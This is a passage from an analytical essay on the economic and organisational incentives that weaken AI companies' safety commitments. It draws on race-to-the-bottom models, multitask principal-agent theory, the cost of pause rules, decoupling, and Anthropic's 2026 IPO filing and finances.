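Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of the n teams chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. The table shows the chance of disaster in a few cases, calculated from their formulas.

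| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Danger rises with the enmity between teams, and usually with the number of teams competing. It falls when skill matters more in deciding the race (a higher µ), because teams then gain less by skimping on precautions. Surprisingly, danger increases when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead.

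Suppose two companies are in the position of the table's first row, and neither knows its own or the other's capabilities. Both choose s = 0.5. Each wins half the time, and half of those wins end in disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both kept a promise of complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5.

But if company A keeps the promise, company B can gain by secretly breaking it. B then wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so its payoff is s × (1 − s²/2), which is highest when s is about 0.82.

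| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| B secretly cuts its safety to 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 12% |
| Neither makes a promise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

If A expects B to cheat, its best reply is to cut its own safety to about 0.70. B's best reply to that is about 0.62, and the cuts continue until both companies are back at 0.5.

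B has reason to keep its promise if A can discover cheating while the race is still on. A would then cut its own safety to 0.70, and B's payoff would fall to about 0.32, less than if it had kept the promise. A fine could also deter B. Cheating gains B only 0.044, so a fine it was certain to pay would have to exceed 4.4 percent of the value of winning. If B had only a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be twice as large. If winning were worth $100 billion, even the certain fine would have to exceed $4.4 billion, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

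These two companies would choose complete safety without any promise if their enmity were 0.5 or less. But a company that expects its rivals to be careless has a strong reason to win even if it bears them no ill will. Jacob Coxon says many of his colleagues at Anthropic thought this way.

If the race were the main reason for weak commitments, leaders would refuse to limit themselves alone but support limits on everyone. Much of their conduct fits this pattern, including the competitor clauses in their frameworks. Anthropic took the same position when it registered its shares for sale in October 2026. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

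The companies also release models at almost the same time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and two Google models all appeared shortly before Anthropic's listing in November, as Zvi noted that week. If one company had held its model back for a month, its customers could have tried its competitors' models in the meantime.

The race does not explain other gaps well. Google's framework doesn't assign an owner to each risk or protect staff who speak up, and promising either would not have delayed a launch. SaferAI gave Anthropic 49 percent for governance and Google 12 percent, although both were in the same race. Companies also paused some work in 2026 while their rivals were free to continue.

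The model is also much simpler than the industry. It has one race and one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and share the market. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In a discussion listed under *ai arms race* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. If so, a company would keep some precautions, but it could still neglect those that protect only outsiders.

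### What each group gets credit for

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is teaching. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or clear writing. This pay scheme might make the teaching worse even though the scores go up.

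The same can happen to an executive who divides her effort between launching products and writing safety rules. In a simple version of the model, let L be her effort on launches and R her effort on rules. She gets a reward of a for each unit of L and b for each unit of R, where b might be nothing more than her own sense that the rules matter. Her effort costs her ½L² + ½R² + ½LR. The last term means that the more she does of one task, the more tiring the other becomes. She does best when:

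L = (a − ½b) / 0.75

R = (b − ½a) / 0.75

If both rewards are 1, she puts 0.67 into each task. If the reward for launches rises to 1.5, her effort on launches doubles to 1.33 and her effort on rules halves to 0.33. If it rises to 2, she stops working on rules. Her effort on rules falls even though she cares about them as much as before and nobody has told her to neglect them.

Researchers at AI companies have their own measurable output in published papers, which carry their names and bring citations, invitations and job offers. Executives can point to launches and revenue. Turning a finding into a rule brings little credit in either job. It takes months of meetings about definitions and produces a paragraph in a policy with no listed author. If this explanation is right, companies should have plenty of research and product safeguards but few people responsible for connecting them to policy.

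Google fits this prediction quite well because it has a strong research record but has named no one as responsible for its risks. Delaney and colleagues also counted more papers on interpretability than on safety evaluations, which are much closer to a rule. Both patterns could have other causes. Outsiders haven't seen how these companies decide on promotions or bonuses, so they can't check directly what the companies reward.

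Figures on spending are also scarce. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research. Anthropic had earlier said that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research, based on one week in July. That share is low for a company that puts safety first, but it is weak evidence of neglect because some safety work, such as interviewing biologists or writing policy, needs hardly any computing power.

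Safety ratings also test the theory, because they make commitments visible. If leaders put effort into whatever outsiders can measure, they should have copied the best clauses from rivals' frameworks. Google instead made several promises vaguer, and its SaferAI score stayed at 20 percent. A low score therefore seems to need consequences, such as lost customers or recruits, before leaders will weigh it against revenue.

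Holmström and Milgrom proposed weakening the rewards for a measurable task when a task that is harder to measure also matters, or giving the two tasks to different people. OpenAI instead combined the two jobs in July 2026, when it put safety and research under one executive. Mark Chen argued that this would involve safety staff earlier, and he may be right, but the multitask model suggests that the executive needs some reason to spend time on safety work that is hard to measure.

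### What a binding rule costs

A company knows roughly what safety research will cost, because it sets the budget in advance. In return it gets a better reputation and an easier time hiring people who care about safety. A binding rule is cheap to write, but it may later stop a valuable launch. Its expected cost is:

chance that the rule stops the launch × weeks of delay × weekly value of the launch

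Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi, about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model added a tenth to that, each week of delay would cost $130 million. That figure and the others in the table are illustrative.

| How close the model is to the threshold | Chance of a delay | Length | Expected cost | Cost if the delay happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 5% | 4 weeks | $26 million | $520 million |
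| Nearer | 20% | 6 weeks | $156 million | $780 million |
| Very near | 50% | 13 weeks | $845 million | $1.7 billion |

A team of 50 safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year. The rule costs less than the team when models are far from the threshold, but about 17 times as much when they are very near it. A leader could therefore sincerely agree to the rule in 2023 and find the same rule too expensive to keep in 2026.

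The weekly value is the hardest of these figures to estimate. The company loses little if customers keep using the old model and switch later, but even a short delay could cost it revenue for years if they move to a rival and stay there. Anthropic has reason to worry about losing customers this way. Its revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter. Zvi considers that disappointing for the company and attributes it partly to users liking its models less than OpenAI's. In 2025, two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and neither had a long-term contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

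The formula also overstates what a company gives up by making a promise, because leaders sometimes delay a model without a rule. If they would have chosen to wait in half the cases where the rule applied, the company gives something up only in the other half, when it would otherwise have released the model. Outsiders get extra protection only in those same cases, so a rule that requires the company to give up nothing probably doesn't change what it does.

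The calculation should also include accidents. A rule that lowered the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point would be worth $200 million to the company, more than the $156 million it costs in the table's middle row. A leader who thought only about money might accept it. But the company can estimate next month's sales much better than the chance of an accident that has never happened, and its accounts may not include the harm to people outside the company.

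If leaders value discretion, we would expect them to accept rules that only require paperwork and resist rules that can stop a launch, especially as a threshold gets closer. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite fits this closely, since it added reports and outside reviews but withdrew the general promise to pause as the company's models approached a threshold. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its voluntary framework still requires a halt at the Critical level.

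In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Rohan Sharma, an adviser on AI standards, proposes that boards estimate the cost of a delay before they approve a launch. The finance chief would work out how a 90-day pause would affect cash, customer contracts and pay. He argues that a board that budgets for speed but not for restraint "has already tilted the decision".

Anthropic could afford the pause. It had $16.3 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so it spent about $17 billion on operations in those six months. Ninety days at that rate would cost $8.5 billion. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its existing models would keep earning money during a pause on new ones.

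Anthropic's costs are rising quickly, though. Under one set of contracts, it agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which the company expected in December (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). That would add about another $9.3 billion over 90 days. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* identifies the underlying problem: Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, while many of its costs are fixed. The company can survive a pause, but each new contract makes slow growth more dangerous.

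### Policies written for an audience

Organisations sometimes adopt a policy because other people expect it, and then carry on working as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). A school, for example, can employ certified teachers and adopt an official curriculum, which satisfies parents and officials, while the head rarely checks what happens in the classroom. Meyer and Rowan thought such an arrangement could be stable because the policy earns outsiders' trust, staff can get on with their work, and everyone avoids inspections that would reveal the gap between policy and practice.

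This suggests that many AI companies would adopt similar frameworks once governments and the press expected them, that the frameworks would have little effect on releases, and that companies would be reluctant to let anyone inspect how they used them. Frameworks did spread quickly after the Seoul summit. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share evaluation results, and outside audits are still uncommon.

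A useful comparison is Responsible Care, a programme the US chemical industry introduced in the late 1980s after the disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on health, safety and pollution, but at first the programme had no explicit penalties for those that didn't. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report. They found that members improved more slowly than companies that had never joined. A company could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

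James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested decoupling more directly in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). They checked whether large American corporations that announced share buybacks, which investors liked, then bought any shares. Many didn't. Failure to follow through was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board, and where the company had ties to others that had done the same. If AI companies behave similarly, we should trust policies least at companies like Meta and xAI, where one person can overrule everyone else.

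Companies' revisions to their safety frameworks are evidence against pure decoupling. If a framework had no effect on daily work, leaders would have no reason to weaken it, since they could simply ignore it. Yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all rewrote theirs and accepted criticism for doing so. Anthropic also applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under its policy and later opened its offices and records to METR, whereas a company with a purely ceremonial policy would keep inspectors out. The law now makes a ceremonial policy riskier as well, because a company can be fined for ignoring its own framework.

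Decoupling is also better at explaining why companies break promises than why they never make them. A company that writes policies for show would promise a lot and do little, but Siméon Campos complained that Google did good research and promised little. The theory fits Google only if its research, rather than its promises, earns outsiders' trust. A company can point to its safety papers when journalists ask about risk, and the papers don't limit what its product teams may release. This could happen even if every researcher were sincere.

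### Revenue and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, plus $26 billion from a private sale, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting shares and options that employees have yet to receive.

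| Anthropic's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | $80.7 billion |
| Operating loss, first half of 2026 | $693 million |
| Capital raised before the listing | $141.1 billion |

The net loss is mostly an accounting effect, because the rise in Anthropic's value increased what the company owed to holders of its convertible notes. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter.

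For a company this large, the effect of a pause on the share price could matter more than the lost sales. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost $780 million in lost sales. If the announcement also made investors doubt Anthropic's growth and the shares fell by 5 percent, shareholders would lose about $88 billion, more than a hundred times as much. The price might recover after the launch, or even rise if investors thought the company had avoided an accident, but executives have to decide before they know which will happen.

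Analysts at the data company PitchBook expect Anthropic's shares to be weak in 2027 because it will release locked-up shares in stages around its first earnings reports. Executives may be particularly reluctant to announce a delay just before one of those dates. Quarterly reports also worsen the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, since investors will see revenue to the nearest million dollars but no comparable number for safety.

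Anthropic was unusually open about these tensions in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before selling shares. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list does not mean that a company has committed to reducing them.

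Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to share limited funds with computing power and staff. Anthropic wrote that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. That schedule is hard to combine with a strict pause commitment, because a pause at any time would hold up a launch. Anthropic released its next Opus model ten days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier.

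In the filing, Anthropic also promises to pursue AI "for the benefit of humanity", which it calls its Company Purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the term appears 42 times, alongside the warning that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. Experts interviewed for La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the company has wide leeway in how it measures that good. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Anthropic's legal form makes a pause easier to defend against shareholders but does not require one.

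Ordinary shareholders will find it difficult to push Anthropic toward or away from a pause. The founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, so outside investors can't vote the leaders out. To enforce the trust's terms in court, an outside investor must hold at least a tenth of a certain class of votes for a year, according to Sharma. Investors' remaining influence is through the share price, which affects Anthropic's ability to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

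OpenAI's actions are some evidence that safety concerns can outweigh the incentive to go public. It filed confidentially for its own IPO in June, but Sam Altman has since signalled that it won't go ahead amid growing safety risks, the Los Angeles Times reported in September. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week. OpenAI could still have had financial reasons to wait. Mint reports that its losses deepened in the second quarter, which would make it harder to sell shares at a high price.

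### Where their interests overlap

Researchers own shares too. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the listing made millionaires of thousands of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. Suppose a safety researcher has 20,000 shares, worth about $1.9 million at the first day's close. If a pause lowered the price by 10 percent, she would lose about $190,000. Her pay depends on successful launches much as an executive's does, although the amounts differ.

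Equity may affect a researcher's hopes more than what she says. Her objection in a meeting is unlikely to move the share price, so it puts little of her money at risk. Public criticism is riskier because it could affect the price and perhaps her job. Staff testimony is consistent with this, since the harshest public critics have mostly been people who were leaving. If equity does affect what staff hope for, they might not vote for stricter limits if they had the chance.

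Anthropic's employees can vote on some special matters. According to Zvi, they receive a separate class of share with no financial value, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust if these employees side with them. Employees who have pledged most of their shares have less of their own money at stake in a pause, though the charities they support would lose money instead.

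Leaders have good reason to fear accidents. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. The company may also have to withdraw or retrain models that turn out to have dangerous abilities "at significant expense", according to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. So even an executive who thinks only about profit would pay for some safety work.

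When an accident at one company hurts them all, each has too little reason to prevent it alone. Suppose that five companies each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing such an accident. The chance of at least one is 9.6 percent. If Anthropic reduced its own risk to zero, at its own expense, the chance would fall only to 7.8 percent. If all five halved their risk, it would fall to 4.9 percent. A leader who sincerely fears accidents could therefore refuse a strict rule for her own company and ask the government for a moderate one that covers everybody. Teams in the race model also cut their precautions, even though they all fear a disaster equally.

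Some safety work also helps to sell products. Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. A business that lets an AI agent read its email will pay for a model that resists attempts by strangers to take control of it. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that investors should worry about misbehaving models because they affect whether AI companies can grow at all.

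Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. A drug company gains nothing when a model refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it may lose time if the same safeguard blocks its own chemists. Kreps thinks Chinese open-source models will probably answer almost anything, and she expects competition from them to put pressure on these restrictions in particular. Leaders and researchers can easily agree on safety work that customers want, but they are more likely to disagree about safeguards that mainly protect people who will never buy the product. Most of the safeguards that safety frameworks require are of this second kind.
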